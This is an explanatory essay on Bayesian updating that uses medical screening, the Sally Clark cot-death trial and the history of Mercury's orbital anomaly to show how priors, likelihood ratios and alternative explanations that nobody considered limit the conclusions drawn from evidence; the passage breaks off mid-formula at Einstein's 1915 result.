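# Bayesian updating: how it changes beliefs, and why it does not deliver certainty

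## What Bayesian updating is, with a medical test as the example

Bayesian updating is a method for revising beliefs using new evidence. It treats belief as a matter of degree. Someone who is 80% confident that a claim is true has a *credence* of 0.8 in it, on a scale from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). How much new evidence raises or lowers a credence depends on how confident the person was beforehand and how strongly each competing hypothesis predicted that evidence.

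Bayesian updating is named after Thomas Bayes, a British clergyman whose essay on the subject was published in 1763, after his death. Richard Price found the work, and the encyclopedia article *Bayes' theorem* credits him with recognizing its importance, correcting it, adding to it and finding a use for it. The writer Sharon McGrayne thinks "Bayes–Price rule" would be a fairer name. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, which follows the philosopher John Earman here, the essay already contains the two core ideas of the modern theory, that credences should obey the laws of probability and that they should change in one particular way when evidence comes in.

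Medical screening is the usual example. Suppose that 1% of people have a disease, and that a test for it is positive for 90% of people who have the disease and 9% of people who do not. Someone with no symptoms tests positive. How likely is this person to have the disease?

*What are natural frequencies?* (Gigerenzer, 2011) recommends counting people, and uses these figures for breast cancer and mammography. Of 1,000 women, ten have cancer, and nine of those ten test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, about 89 also test positive. Nine of the 98 women who test positive therefore have cancer, or 9.2%, so a woman with a positive result is still much more likely not to have cancer than to have it.

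The parts of this calculation have standard names. The *hypothesis space* is the list of hypotheses among which a person divides their credence, here "ill" and "not ill". The hypotheses must exclude one another and together cover every possibility. The *prior* is the credence in a hypothesis before seeing the evidence (1% for "ill"), and the *posterior* is the credence afterwards (9.2%). A *likelihood* is the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true. The likelihood of a positive result is 90% under "ill" and 9% under "not ill". These figures do not have to add up to 100%, because they describe different groups of people.

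People easily confuse a likelihood with its converse, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates the difference with American deaths in 2000. About 57% of those who died that year were 75 or older, but only 8.2% of people aged 75 or older died. Both percentages have the same numerator, 1.36 million deaths, and differ only in the denominator.

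### The theorem and the rule for changing one's mind

Write H for the hypothesis that the patient is ill, E for the positive result, and P(H | E) for the probability of H given E. By definition, P(H | E) is the probability of H and E together, divided by the probability of E. The probability of H and E together also equals P(E | H) × P(H). Putting the two facts together gives Bayes's theorem:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

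P(E), the overall chance of a positive result among ill and healthy people, is 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.99 = 0.0981. The theorem then gives 0.009 / 0.0981, or 9.2%, the same result as the head count.

A version in odds is often quicker. The *odds* of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability of its rival, so a 1% chance of illness means odds of 1 to 99. The *likelihood ratio*, which many authors call a Bayes factor, is the likelihood under one hypothesis divided by the likelihood under the other. In these terms:

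posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 0.90 / 0.09 = 10. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99 by 10 gives posterior odds of 10 to 99, which is a probability of 10/109, or 9.2%, as before. This calculation doesn't require P(E), only how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other.

Bayes' theorem relates probabilities that a person holds at a single time, so it does not by itself require a change of belief. Before taking the test, the patient can calculate that illness would be 9.2% probable given a positive result. Adopting a credence of 9.2% after a positive result requires a separate norm, *conditionalization*, which is that the new credence in a hypothesis should equal the old credence in it given the evidence learned.

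Someone could follow the theorem and still break this norm. Suppose the patient agrees beforehand that a positive result would make illness 9.2% probable, but after seeing one becomes 90% confident of being ill and 10% confident of being well. The new credences add up to 1 and obey every law of probability, as the old ones did. Any fault is in the change from the old credences to the new ones.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Bayesian epistemology breaks conditionalization into steps, which can be applied to this case. Before the test there are four possibilities: ill with a positive result (0.9%), ill with a negative result (0.1%), well with a positive result (8.91%), and well with a negative result (90.09%). The positive result rules out the two possibilities that include a negative one, so their credence drops to zero. The remaining two add up to 9.81%. Scaling both up by the same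 factor restores the total to 100%, giving 9.2% for "ill" and 90.8% for "well", and keeps their ratio at about 1 to 10. The factor is the same because both possibilities include a positive result, so the result by itself gives no reason to favour either.

The rule applies only when the person is certain of E and has learned nothing else. Philosophers have defended conditionalization with arguments about sure betting losses and the accuracy of credences, though not all of them think it always holds. Howson (1993), in *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency*, accepts it as a description of how an ideal reasoner responds to new information, but makes an exception for someone who foresees that a brain lesion is about to impair their judgement.

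### How the prior and the likelihoods limit the conclusion

The same positive result supports very different conclusions in different people. The table applies the test from the example to four priors.

| Prior | After one positive result | After one negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 0.11% |
| 10% | 52.6% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 90.9% | 9.9% |

No test result would change a prior of exactly 0 or 1. People have long disputed where priors should come from in general, but in screening an obvious candidate is the *base rate*, the share of people in the relevant population who have the disease.

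The prior has a large effect in practice. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, cite figures from the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, for a rapid coronavirus test. The test detects 80% of infections and wrongly flags 2% of uninfected people, so its likelihood ratio is 40. With this same test, 2.0% of positive results are correct when 5 in 10,000 people are infected, and 81.6% are correct when 1,000 in 10,000 are.

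The likelihoods also limit how far a positive result can raise the probability of illness, and for a rare condition the false positive rate matters much more than the rate of missed cases. If the test in the example caught every case of the disease instead of 90% of them, a positive result would raise the probability of illness to 10.1% rather than 9.2%, because there would still be 89 false positives in every thousand people tested. Cutting the false positive rate from 9% to 0.9% of healthy people instead would raise the figure to about 50%.

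In the example, a likelihood ratio of 10 therefore gives odds of 10 to 99, not 10 to 1. A patient who mistook the ratio for the final odds would overestimate them by a factor of 99. Wagenmakers, Etz and colleagues (2018), in *The Single Most Prevalent Misinterpretation of Bayes’ Rule*, consider this the most common mistake newcomers make. They point out that a model that predicted the data five times better than another is five times more plausible only if the two were equally plausible to begin with.

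One of their illustrations is an experiment on precognition that the psychologist Daryl Bem published in 2011. One hundred Cornell undergraduates repeatedly guessed which of two curtains on a screen was hiding a picture, and were right 53.1% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The likelihood ratio in favour of precognition is about 2 or about 11, depending on how large an effect precognition is assumed to have. If we accept the higher figure, a sceptic whose prior odds on precognition were one in a million should raise them to eleven in a million, which is still low enough to justify scepticism.

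Karl Popper used this gap as an objection. In his example, someone throws a fair die and learns only that the number is even. The probability of a six rises from 1/6 to 1/3, and the probability of any other number falls from 5/6 to 2/3. The information therefore supports "six" and counts against "not six", yet "not six" remains twice as probable. Popper concluded that the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis cannot be a probability. Wagenmakers and colleagues agree, but see no contradiction in the example. They measure support by the likelihood ratio, which is 5/2 in favour of "six", while the posterior combines that ratio with prior odds of 5 to 1 against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the theorem similarly distinguishes incremental evidence, which is what new data adds, from total evidence, and it attributes the *base-rate fallacy* to confusing the two. A positive test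 is strong incremental evidence of illness, but the total evidence also includes the fact that 99 people in 100 are well.

### Second and third results

More positive results can overcome a low prior. If a second test also comes back positive, and its errors are independent of the first test's, the ratio of 10 applies again. The odds rise from 10:99 to 100:99, which is just over 50%. A third positive result would raise the credence to 91%, and a fourth to 99%.

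For the multiplication to be valid, the results have to be independent *given the patient's true state*. This means that among ill people the first result carries no information about the second, and that the same holds among healthy people. The results can still be related when the patient's state is unknown. Before any testing, the chance that a given result will be positive is 9.8%. After one positive result, the chance that the next will also be positive is 16.4%, but only because the patient is now more likely to be ill, so the multiplication is still valid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* treats such independence as the usual situation for distinct experiments, once one has fixed the hypothesis and the background assumptions about how the instruments work.

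Repeats of one test on one patient are often an exception, because a false positive usually has a cause that may well persist. A harmless cyst that looks like a tumour on Monday's scan will look like one on Friday's. Suppose that, among healthy people who have tested positive once, 45% would test positive again, instead of 9%, while ill patients still test positive 90% of the time. The second positive then has a likelihood ratio of 2 rather than 10, and the two positives together raise the credence that the patient is ill to about 17%, not 50%. In the extreme case, anyone who tests positive once will do so every time, so repeats add no information and the credence stays at 9.2%. A different kind of test that goes wrong for different reasons would be much more informative than a repeat of the same one.

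### What doctors conclude from a positive result

Gigerenzer gave the mammography problem to 160 gynaecologists at the start of a training session on understanding risk. A woman with a positive result has about a 9% chance of having cancer, but 60% of the doctors answered 80% to 90%, and 19% answered 1%. The high answers are close to the test's detection rate, as though the doctors had confused the probability of a positive result given cancer with the probability of cancer given a positive result. The 1% answer is the base rate, as though the woman had never taken the test. In Gigerenzer's earlier work with Ulrich Hoffrage, German doctors' estimates also ranged from 1% to 90%, and 90% was the most frequent answer.

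The doctors then learned to restate the percentages as counts of people, which Gigerenzer calls natural frequencies, and by the end of the session 87% could work out the answer. Counts help because they include the base rate. The figure of nine women out of 1,000 already reflects that only ten had cancer, whereas the statement that the test detects 90% of cancers leaves out the base rate, so the doctor has to multiply by it.

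In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) report a larger survey that can distinguish between different mistakes. They invited 723 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in American primary care, and 553 answered in full, a little over half of them still in residency. One question described a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test that catches every case but is wrong for 5% of healthy people. Respondents had to estimate the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease. The correct answer is 2%, but the median answer was 95%. This is pure base-rate neglect, since respondents had been given the prevalence.

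The survey also described patients without giving a base rate, so respondents had to estimate it themselves. For a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms and no particular risk factors, the median estimate of the chance of breast cancer was 5% before a mammogram and 50% after a positive one. The published evidence puts those chances at 0.2% to 0.3% and at 3% to 9%. The median figures suggest that respondents made a different mistake this time, starting from too high a probability but updating about correctly. Morgan and colleagues put the likelihood ratio of a positive mammogram at between 13 and 33, so anyone who started at 5% and updated correctly would finish between about 41% and 63%, a range that includes the median answer of 50%. Respondents also overstated the starting probability in the scenarios on pneumonia, heart disease and urinary infection, and Morgan and colleagues attribute most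 of the error to this. How accurately respondents weighed the test results varied. The researchers used each person's estimates before and after a test to calculate the likelihood ratio that the person had implicitly applied. For urine cultures the median was 9, which matches the evidence. For a positive exercise stress test it was 21, where the evidence supports between 2 and 2.7.

People make these errors with some confidence. Hefter and colleagues gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight screening-type problems and asked how certain they were of each answer. Depending on the problem, 65% to 93% of the answers were wrong. In a score that weighted answers by confidence, wrong answers outweighed right ones for both physicians and students. Specialists and senior physicians did better than residents, but the size of that difference is very uncertain because one group had 19 people and the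 other had 11.

### Why no one can plan to be persuaded

Before the result arrives, the patient knows that it will change their credence. A positive result will take it from 1% up to 9.2%, and a negative result will take it down to 0.11%. Averaged over the two results, however, the expected change is zero. The derivation is short. Either E happens or it does not, so

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)

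and, by the definition of conditional probability,

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not-E) × P(not-E)

The right-hand side is the average of the two possible posteriors, each weighted by the probability of the result that would produce it. So for anyone who intends to follow conditionalization, the expected posterior equals the prior. In the example, the probability of a positive result is 9.81% and that of a negative result is 90.19%. The positive result contributes 0.0981 × 9.17% ≈ 0.9% to the average, and the negative result contributes 0.9019 × 0.11% ≈ 0.1%. These add up to the prior of 1%.

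Rises and falls can still have different probabilities. Nine times in ten the patient's credence will fall by a little under one percentage point, and one time in ten it will rise by about eight. The larger size of the rise offsets its lower probability. Someone who is already nearly sure of a hypothesis will probably become slightly more confident, with a small chance of becoming much less confident.

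Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality, named the principle in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) and illustrated it with the witch trials. In 1631 the priest Friedrich Spee, who had heard the confessions of condemned women, described how their accusers reasoned. They took fear in prison as proof of guilt, but they also took calm as proof, because they believed witches put on a bold front. No assignment of probabilities makes both inferences valid. If calm raises the probability that the accused is a witch, fear must lower it, because otherwise the average of the two posteriors would be higher than the prior. An accuser who expects to become more convinced by either observation should already be more convinced, or has misjudged the strength of the evidence.

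Choosing what to report does not avoid the rule either. Suppose a clinic runs three independent tests on a patient and mentions only that at least one came back positive. A healthy person has a 25% chance of getting at least one positive in three tests, so the likelihood ratio is about 4 and the correct posterior is 3.9%. If the patient instead treats the report as a single positive result, their credence rises to 9.2%, which is too high. A policy of reporting only the welcome results makes each one weaker evidence, provided that the listener knows about the policy.

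The principle applies only to a person's own expectations about their own credence. Among patients who are ill, the average credence will rise to 8.3% after one test, and among healthy patients it will fall to 0.93%. *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* (Wagenmakers, 2025) illustrates this for two equally probable models, where a model's expected gain in probability if it is true equals its expected loss if it is false. Patients cannot use this difference between the groups because they do not know which group they belong to.

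A person can also consistently expect someone else's belief to move towards their own. Suppose the doctor has noticed something and puts the chance of illness at 10%, while the patient puts it at 1%. The doctor thinks a positive result is more likely than the patient does, and so expects the patient's credence to rise, on average to about 1.7%. The economics paper *Information Validates the Prior* proves a general result of this kind: under certain conditions, one person can expect more informative evidence to bring another person's estimate closer to the first person's initial estimate. Two people who disagree may therefore each expect the same test to move the other towards their own view.

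After four independent positive results, updating by Bayes' rule has raised the patient's credence in being ill from 1% to 99%. The 99% still depends on the base rate, the test's two error rates, and the assumptions that its errors are independent and that the list of hypotheses is complete. A clinic can check most of these. They are much harder to check in a criminal trial or a search for a missing aircraft, and in science the true explanation may be one nobody has thought of. When a calculation in such a case gives a probability close to 1, it can be hard to tell how much of that figure comes from the evidence and how much from what people assumed before they looked at it.

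## The Sally Clark trial: rare evidence and the need to compare explanations

On 9 November 1999 a jury at Chester Crown Court convicted Sally Clark, an English solicitor, of murdering her two baby sons. An expert witness had told the jury that the chance of two natural cot deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. Clark spent three years in prison before the Court of Appeal quashed both convictions in January 2003. The 1 in 73 million figure involved two mistakes about probability, and even a calculation that corrects both leaves out the explanation that won the appeal.

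The Court of Appeal's *Clark, R v* (2003) describes the deaths of Sally Clark's two sons. Christopher died on 13 December 1996, aged 11 weeks, and the pathologist, Alan Williams, attributed his death to a chest infection. Harry, born three weeks early, died on 26 January 1998, aged 8 weeks. Williams concluded that someone had shaken Harry, then went back to Christopher's case and decided that his death had been unnatural too. No one had noticed a suspicious injury on either boy while he was alive, and what evidence there was suggested that their parents loved them and looked after them well. The case therefore depended on the medical evidence, about which the experts disagreed. Several of them, including two called by the prosecution, would have recorded the cause of both deaths as "unascertained". The jury convicted Clark by ten votes to two.

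### How the figure was made

The statistic came from Roy Meadow, a professor of paediatrics who testified for the prosecution. He took it from a large government-funded study of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), or cot death. Doctors use this label when a baby under one dies suddenly and a full investigation finds no cause. The risk varied with the mother's age, whether anyone in the household smoked and whether anyone earned a wage. For families with none of the risk factors, like the Clarks, the study put it at 1 in 8,543. Meadow told the jury to multiply this figure by itself:

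1/8,543 × 1/8,543 ≈ 1/73,000,000

He said that, with about 700,000 births a year in England, Wales and Scotland, chance would produce such a pair of deaths about once a century. He compared it to backing an 80-to-1 outsider in the Grand National four years running and winning every time.

The probability of two cot deaths in a family is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second *given the first*. Squaring the first probability is correct only if losing one baby does not change the family's risk of losing another. The Royal Statistical Society (2001) objected that Meadow had offered no evidence for this, and that unknown genetic or environmental factors might well make a second death much more likely.

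An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that 1% of low-risk families carry a hidden predisposition that gives each baby a 1 in 100 chance of cot death, and that the risk in other families brings the average to 1 in 8,543. After one cot death, the probability that the family has the predisposition is about 85%, and the risk to the next baby rises to about 1 in 117. Two cot deaths would occur in 1 family in a million, not 1 in 73 million. The first death makes a second more probable because it is evidence that the family has the predisposition, much as a first positive test made a second more probable in the screening example.

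The study's text included a warning that its figures took no account of other factors that might run in families, but the jury saw only the table. Professor Berry, one of the study's editors and a defence witness, did tell them that squaring the number was an illegitimate oversimplification. The national programme that supported parents after a cot death had advised Clark while Harry was alive. The appeal judges later pointed out that if the figure were right, this programme would have been guarding against a negligible risk. The Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) identifies a further fault in the "once a century" remark. The 700,000 births included babies in every kind of family, while the 1 in 73 million applied only to families with the Clarks' low-risk characteristics.

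Not everyone accepts that Meadow blundered. Sesardic (2007), in *Sudden Infant Death or Murder?*, argues that independence is a question for paediatricians rather than statisticians, and quotes several specialists who believed that a cot death does not raise the risk to later siblings. Parents who have lost one baby may also take extra care of the next, which would lower the risk. Studies that did find an increase put it at about two- to sixfold. Sesardic thinks fourfold is the most one could reasonably assume, which would change 1 in 73 million to 1 in 18 million. This is a fair reply to the Society's confidence about the size of the error, but it doesn't supply the evidence that the jury lacked or affect the other mistake.

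### Why a rare event is not proof of guilt

If the figure of 1 in 73 million were exactly right, it would be the probability that a family of this kind loses two babies to cot death. Some newspapers instead reported it as the probability that the Clark babies had died accidentally, which would make Clark's guilt nearly certain. Statisticians call this mistake the *prosecutor's fallacy*. It means confusing the probability of the evidence if the defendant is innocent with the probability that the defendant is innocent given the evidence. Many of Gigerenzer's doctors seem to have made the same mistake with a positive mammogram.

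The fallacy leaves out how improbable the alternative is. It is also extremely rare for a parent to murder two infants. If this happened in 1 family in 730 million, then among families with two infant deaths of this kind there would be ten innocent families for every guilty one, and a mother about whom nothing else was known would be 91% likely to be innocent. Correcting the independence assumption does not remove the fallacy. Someone who replaced 1 in 73 million with 1 in 130,000, and read that as the probability of innocence, would still be more than 99.999% sure of guilt.

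Meadow's words could be read either way. Under cross-examination he gave 1 in 73 million as "the chance of the children dying naturally in these circumstances". The trial judge warned the jury that "we do not convict people in these courts on statistics". At Clark's first appeal, in October 2000, the judges agreed that the figure did not help decide whether two deaths that had already happened were natural, and called it a distraction. They still dismissed the appeal because they thought the other evidence was overwhelming. But the judges in 2003 suspected that the figure, and especially the comparison with the Grand National, "may have had a major effect" on the jury.

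### Two natural deaths or two murders

The Royal Statistical Society proposed comparing the two explanations. In odds form, the comparison has three parts:

- how common a first cot death is, compared with a first infant murder
- how probable a second cot death is after a first, compared with a second murder after a first
- how probable the medical evidence is if both deaths were cot deaths, compared with how probable it is if both were murders

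The first two ratios multiplied together are the prior odds, and the third is the likelihood ratio.

Ray Hill, a mathematician at Salford University, estimated the first two. Helen Joyce, writing in the mathematics magazine Plus, reports Hill's finding that a baby whose sibling has died a cot death is between 10 and 22 times as likely as average to die the same way. In the general population the risk of a first cot death is 1 in 1,303, so the risk of a second is roughly 1 in 100. For murder, Sesardic quotes later figures from Hill's 2004 paper, *Multiple sudden infant deaths*. About 1 baby in 21,700 is a homicide victim, and the probability of a second killing after a first is 0.0078. Together these estimates give:

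(1/1,303 × 1/100) ÷ (1/21,700 × 0.0078) ≈ 21

So before anyone looks at the medical evidence, two cot deaths are about 21 times as probable as two murders. But this ratio is very sensitive to the inputs, as the table shows.

| Assumptions | Two cot deaths | Two murders | Prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill's estimates | 1 in 130,000 | 1 in 2.8 million | 21 to 1 for cot deaths |
| Hill's, but a second cot death is only 6 times as likely as a first | 1 in 283,000 | 1 in 2.8 million | 10 to 1 for cot deaths |
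| Hill's, but 1 in 10 for a second murder | 1 in 130,000 | 1 in 217,000 | 1.7 to 1 for cot deaths |
| Sesardic's, with independent cot deaths | 1 in 2.1 million | 1 in 81,000 | 26 to 1 for murder |
| Sesardic's, but a second cot death is 4 times as likely as a first | 1 in 520,000 | 1 in 81,000 | 6.5 to 1 for murder |

The third row matches the calculation in *Simple Bayesian Problems*, a set of worked examples on Sharon McGrayne's website, which gives a probability of about 0.6 that the Clark babies died of SIDS.

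Sesardic reverses the odds with two changes. The first is to assume that 10% of recorded cot deaths are undetected murders. This lowers the number of cot deaths by only a tenth but more than doubles the number of murders, because recorded cot deaths are about 16 times as common as recorded murders. Sesardic also puts the chance of a second murder at 1 in 10. He finds Hill's figure of under 1% far too low, because a parent who has killed one baby without being caught still has care of the next. The figure of 1 in 10 comes from Joyce, who thought it almost certainly too high.

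No one can settle this by counting, because the relevant cases are the ones nobody detected. The nearest thing to a direct check is a 2005 study of families in the support programme, described in Newswise's *Repeated unexpected infant deaths most likely to be from natural causes*. The researchers concluded that a second or third sudden death in a family is natural in most cases. Sesardic objects that some families had opted out and that the researchers had counted some suspicious deaths as natural. The researchers thought they had probably included most of the families, and would have known if many mothers had declined. If they are right, Sesardic's prior odds are too unfavourable to parents. The objection about suspicious deaths is harder to answer, because a study can classify deaths no more accurately than the investigations it relies on.

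The choice of prior strongly affects the verdict. Suppose a jury should convict only if guilt is at least 95% probable, which means odds of 19 to 1. If the prior odds are Hill's 21 to 1 in favour of cot deaths, the medical evidence would have to be about 400 times as probable under murder as under cot death to justify a conviction. If they are Sesardic's 26 to 1 in favour of murder, the probability of guilt would exceed 95% before the jury heard any medical evidence. A rule that allowed conviction on that basis would convict some parents solely because they had lost two children.

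Sesardic insists that the medical evidence belongs in the calculation, and criticizes Joyce for reducing it to the fact that both children were dead, which is equally probable under either explanation. The prosecution had pointed to a torn fold of skin inside Christopher's lip, bleeding around Harry's spine, and a healed rib fracture. If real, these findings are more likely after abuse than in a cot death. But some of the medical evidence was in doubt. Berry said that no one had confirmed the fracture, and before the trial a prosecution expert accepted that the bleeding Williams had reported inside Harry's eyes almost certainly resulted from an error in preparing the slides.

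The prosecution also relied on similarities between the deaths. Both babies were around two or three months old, both had been alone with their mother, and each time the father was away or about to go away for work. The Court of Appeal did not accept these similarities as signs of murder. Babies are most vulnerable in their first weeks and spend much of that time alone with their mothers, so natural deaths are likely to show such similarities too. The similarities therefore have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

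### The explanation that neither side had considered

On the day of Harry's post-mortem, Williams had sent samples from the body for bacterial testing. The laboratory found *Staphylococcus aureus* in several places, including the fluid around the brain and spine, which is normally sterile. The bacterium is common and often harmless, but it can kill. Williams did not mention the results in any of his three statements for the trial, and neither the defence nor the prosecution lawyers knew of them. When the jury asked whether there were blood tests for Harry, Williams replied only that some of the post-mortem sample had gone for toxicology and some would have gone for virus studies. The appeal judges did not think that he had knowingly advanced a false case, but they found his explanation for the omission "wholly unacceptable".

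The results came to light after the first appeal. In July 2002 the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, sent the case back to the Court of Appeal. Professor Morris, a pathologist, told the judges that an overwhelming staphylococcal infection was the most likely cause of Harry's death. The fluid also contained white blood cells of a kind that indicates inflammation, and a lot of protein, which suggested that Harry's body had been reacting to the bacteria while he was alive. Dr Klein, an infectious disease specialist called by the prosecution, thought contamination was more likely and said that the pattern did not fit any infection he had seen. Harry had seemed well until shortly before he died. Klein accepted, though, that an unusual reaction to bacterial toxins was possible.

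The judges found the two men equally impressive and did not choose between them. They had to decide only whether the new evidence might reasonably have changed the jury's verdict, and they held that it might. The conviction for Christopher's murder could not stand either, because they doubted that any jury would have been sure of murder from the evidence about him alone. They heard only brief argument about the statistics, but thought that the statistics would probably have been a separate reason to allow the appeal if the issue had been fully argued.

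Death from a diagnosed infection is natural, but it is not SIDS, which by definition has no known cause. So neither Meadow's figure nor the comparison between two cot deaths and two murders included such a death. Most of the doctors at the trial already doubted that Harry's death was true SIDS, so the statistics were about an explanation that few of them favoured. The statistics also did not cover the possibility that one death was natural and the other was not, although the jury had to return a separate verdict on each.

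Leaving out an explanation can distort the result even if every number in the comparison is right. Suppose that, after hearing the trial evidence about Harry, a juror correctly judges murder to be 20 times as probable as SIDS. If those are the only possibilities, the probability of murder is 95%. The juror then learns of the test results and comes to think infection is as probable as murder. The odds of murder, infection and SIDS are now 20 to 20 to 1, so the probability of murder falls to 20/41, or 49%, even though murder is still 20 times as probable as SIDS. The juror's mistake was to calculate the probability of murder from a comparison with SIDS alone.

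### When an unknown explanation is a reason for doubt

Clark's defence eventually had a specific alternative explanation. Defendants sometimes argue that something else must have happened, without saying what. Jellema (2022), in *Reasonable Doubt from Unconceived Alternatives*, asks when this should be enough for an acquittal.

Jellema argues that the problem arises even though "guilty" and "not guilty" cover every possibility, because people do not assess evidence in those terms. To judge how probable a broken lock would be if there had been no burglary, jurors have to imagine what happened instead, which they do by comparing a few specific stories. In a Dutch murder trial discussed in *Analyzing the Simonshaven Case With and Without Probabilities*, the court considered whether the accused had killed the victim or a robber had jumped out of the bushes and done it. No one explicitly discussed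 the possibility that neither story was true, although a conviction required the court to rule that out too.

A new, plausible story can overturn a case for guilt, as the infection evidence did for Clark. A juror with good reason to think that such a story exists should therefore allow for it in advance. Jellema argues that the calculation usually cannot include it, because any number for how probable an undescribed story was to begin with, or how well it would predict the evidence, would be a guess. Jellema instead treats a complete list of explanations as a condition for relying on the result. If the evidence indicates that there are probably plausible stories of innocence that no one has thought of, guilt is not proven, however well the prosecution's story compares with the others.

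Jellema describes four kinds of evidence about whether the list of explanations is complete. The first is the quality of the investigation, including how much time and imagination went into looking for alternatives. The second is the quality of the explanations already on the list, because if they all fit the facts badly, a better one is probably missing. The third is the quality of the evidence in the case, since good evidence tends to reveal any alternatives, while scarce or confusing evidence can leave them unnoticed. The fourth is the difficulty of the case.

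By these criteria, there were grounds for doubt in the Clark case well before anyone found the laboratory results. Williams had reversed his opinion about Christopher. He blamed shaking for Harry's death but agreed that some of the usual signs were absent, and a neuropathologist on his own side could not say how Harry had died. The experts disagreed about what many of the findings meant and whether some of them were present at all. A juror could have noticed all this without knowing that an infection was involved.

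Jellema argues that this reasoning does not make it impossible to convict anyone. No list of stories is ever certain to be complete, so any defence lawyer could appeal to an explanation that no one has thought of, but in Jellema's view the bare possibility of one is not enough. Jurors may assume that their list is complete unless they have good reason to think otherwise, and in many cases they have none.

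A careful investigation is evidence that no plausible explanation has been missed, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify believing that. Jellema uses two fictional detectives to argue this against the legal theorist Amaya, who holds that a list of possible explanations is good enough if investigators did their job responsibly. The first detective, who is lazy and biased, arrives at a jewellery shop where the staff have already caught the robber. The robber confesses, there is camera footage of the crime, and the detective takes only a few sloppy statements. The detective is still justified in believing that there is no other plausible explanation, because any alternative would have to explain away the confession, the witnesses and the film. The second detective is clever and hard-working, and has a murder suspect with a motive, the means and the opportunity. But the witnesses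 contradict one another, some of the traces may be misleading, and the detective cannot see how the facts fit together. This detective has looked hard for an alternative and found none, but still has good reason to suspect that there is one.

This answers the worry in clear cases such as the robbery. It helps less in unclear cases, because Jellema gives no rule for weighing the four kinds of evidence against one another, and leaves open whether the prosecution must show that the list of explanations is complete or the defence must give reasons for thinking it is not. How good the existing stories look also depends partly on whether the list is complete, which is the question the criteria are meant to settle. For example, a strange story can be believable because there seems to be no alternative.

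A year after Clark's release, the Court of Appeal considered the case of Angela Cannings, another mother accused of killing her babies, in *Cannings, R v* (2004). As Community Care reported, the judges ruled that courts should not convict on expert evidence alone where the experts disagree, because medical science was "still at the frontiers of knowledge" about such deaths. The defence does not have to name another cause of death, but saying only that the cause is unknown does not meet the ruling's conditions. The attorney general then ordered an urgent review of 258 convictions of parents for killing their children.

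## Mercury's orbit: when the true explanation has not been thought of

In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory of gravity could explain. Over the next half-century astronomers proposed an undiscovered planet, clouds of dust and a small change to Newton's law, and tested these ideas against one another, but none was right. The correct explanation, Einstein's general theory of relativity, did not exist until 1915. No one could have found it by searching existing records, whereas in the Clark case the evidence for the missing explanation was already in a laboratory report.

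### Vulcan and its rivals

Le Verrier had solved a similar problem before. Uranus was drifting from its predicted path, and Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to pull it off course. On 23 September 1846, Johann Galle looked there from the Berlin Observatory and found Neptune less than one degree from the calculated position.

Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit closest to the Sun, moves slowly around the Sun, mainly because the other planets pull on Mercury. Le Verrier used records of Mercury crossing the face of the Sun between 1697 and 1848, and found that the perihelion was advancing 38 arcseconds a century faster than this pull could explain (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In 1882 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb raised the figure to 43. By modern measurements the total advance is about 575 arcseconds a century, of which the other planets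 cause about 532. The unexplained remainder is only about a hundredth of a degree a century, but it was too large to be a measurement error.

Le Verrier first asked whether Venus might be heavier than astronomers thought. It would have had to be at least a tenth heavier, and would then have disturbed the Earth's orbit too. That left unseen matter between Mercury and the Sun. A single planet of the necessary size ought to have been visible during total eclipses, so Le Verrier leaned towards a swarm of small bodies. Then a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, wrote that he had watched a small black disc cross the Sun on 26 March 1859. Le Verrier visited him without warning, was convinced, and announced the planet in January 1860. It was soon named Vulcan, and its orbit was calculated at just under 20 days. But Le Verrier put its mass at about a seventeenth of Mercury's, far too little to account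 for the anomaly without many other bodies.

The observations were never consistent. Emmanuel Liais, an astronomer in Brazil, had been studying the Sun at the time of Lescarbault's sighting and had seen no disc. Other people reported dark spots crossing the Sun, but the transit that Le Verrier thought possible for 22 March 1877 did not occur. During the eclipse of 29 July 1878, two experienced American observers, James Craig Watson and Lewis Swift, reported unknown objects near the Sun. Others who searched during the same eclipse found nothing, and a critic argued that Watson and Swift had seen ordinary stars. Expeditions from the Lick Observatory photographed the area around the Sun during eclipses in 1901, 1905 and 1908 and found no unknown object bright enough to have the required mass.

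Astronomers also proposed explanations other than Vulcan. In 1894 Asaph Hall pointed out that Mercury's motion would make sense if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of exactly 2. The same change would make the Moon's orbit turn about 140 arcseconds more per century, and Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's motion ruled this out in 1903. In 1906 Hugo von Seeliger proposed that the dust that causes the zodiacal light, a faint glow along the path of the planets, was heavy enough to move Mercury's perihelion. This was harder to refute because no one had measured the density of the dust.

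On 18 November 1915 Einstein told the Prussian Academy of Sciences that his new theory gave the right figure. In general relativity an orbit turns a little on every circuit even if nothing but the Sun acts on the planet. The angle is

6πGM / (c² × a × (1 − e²))

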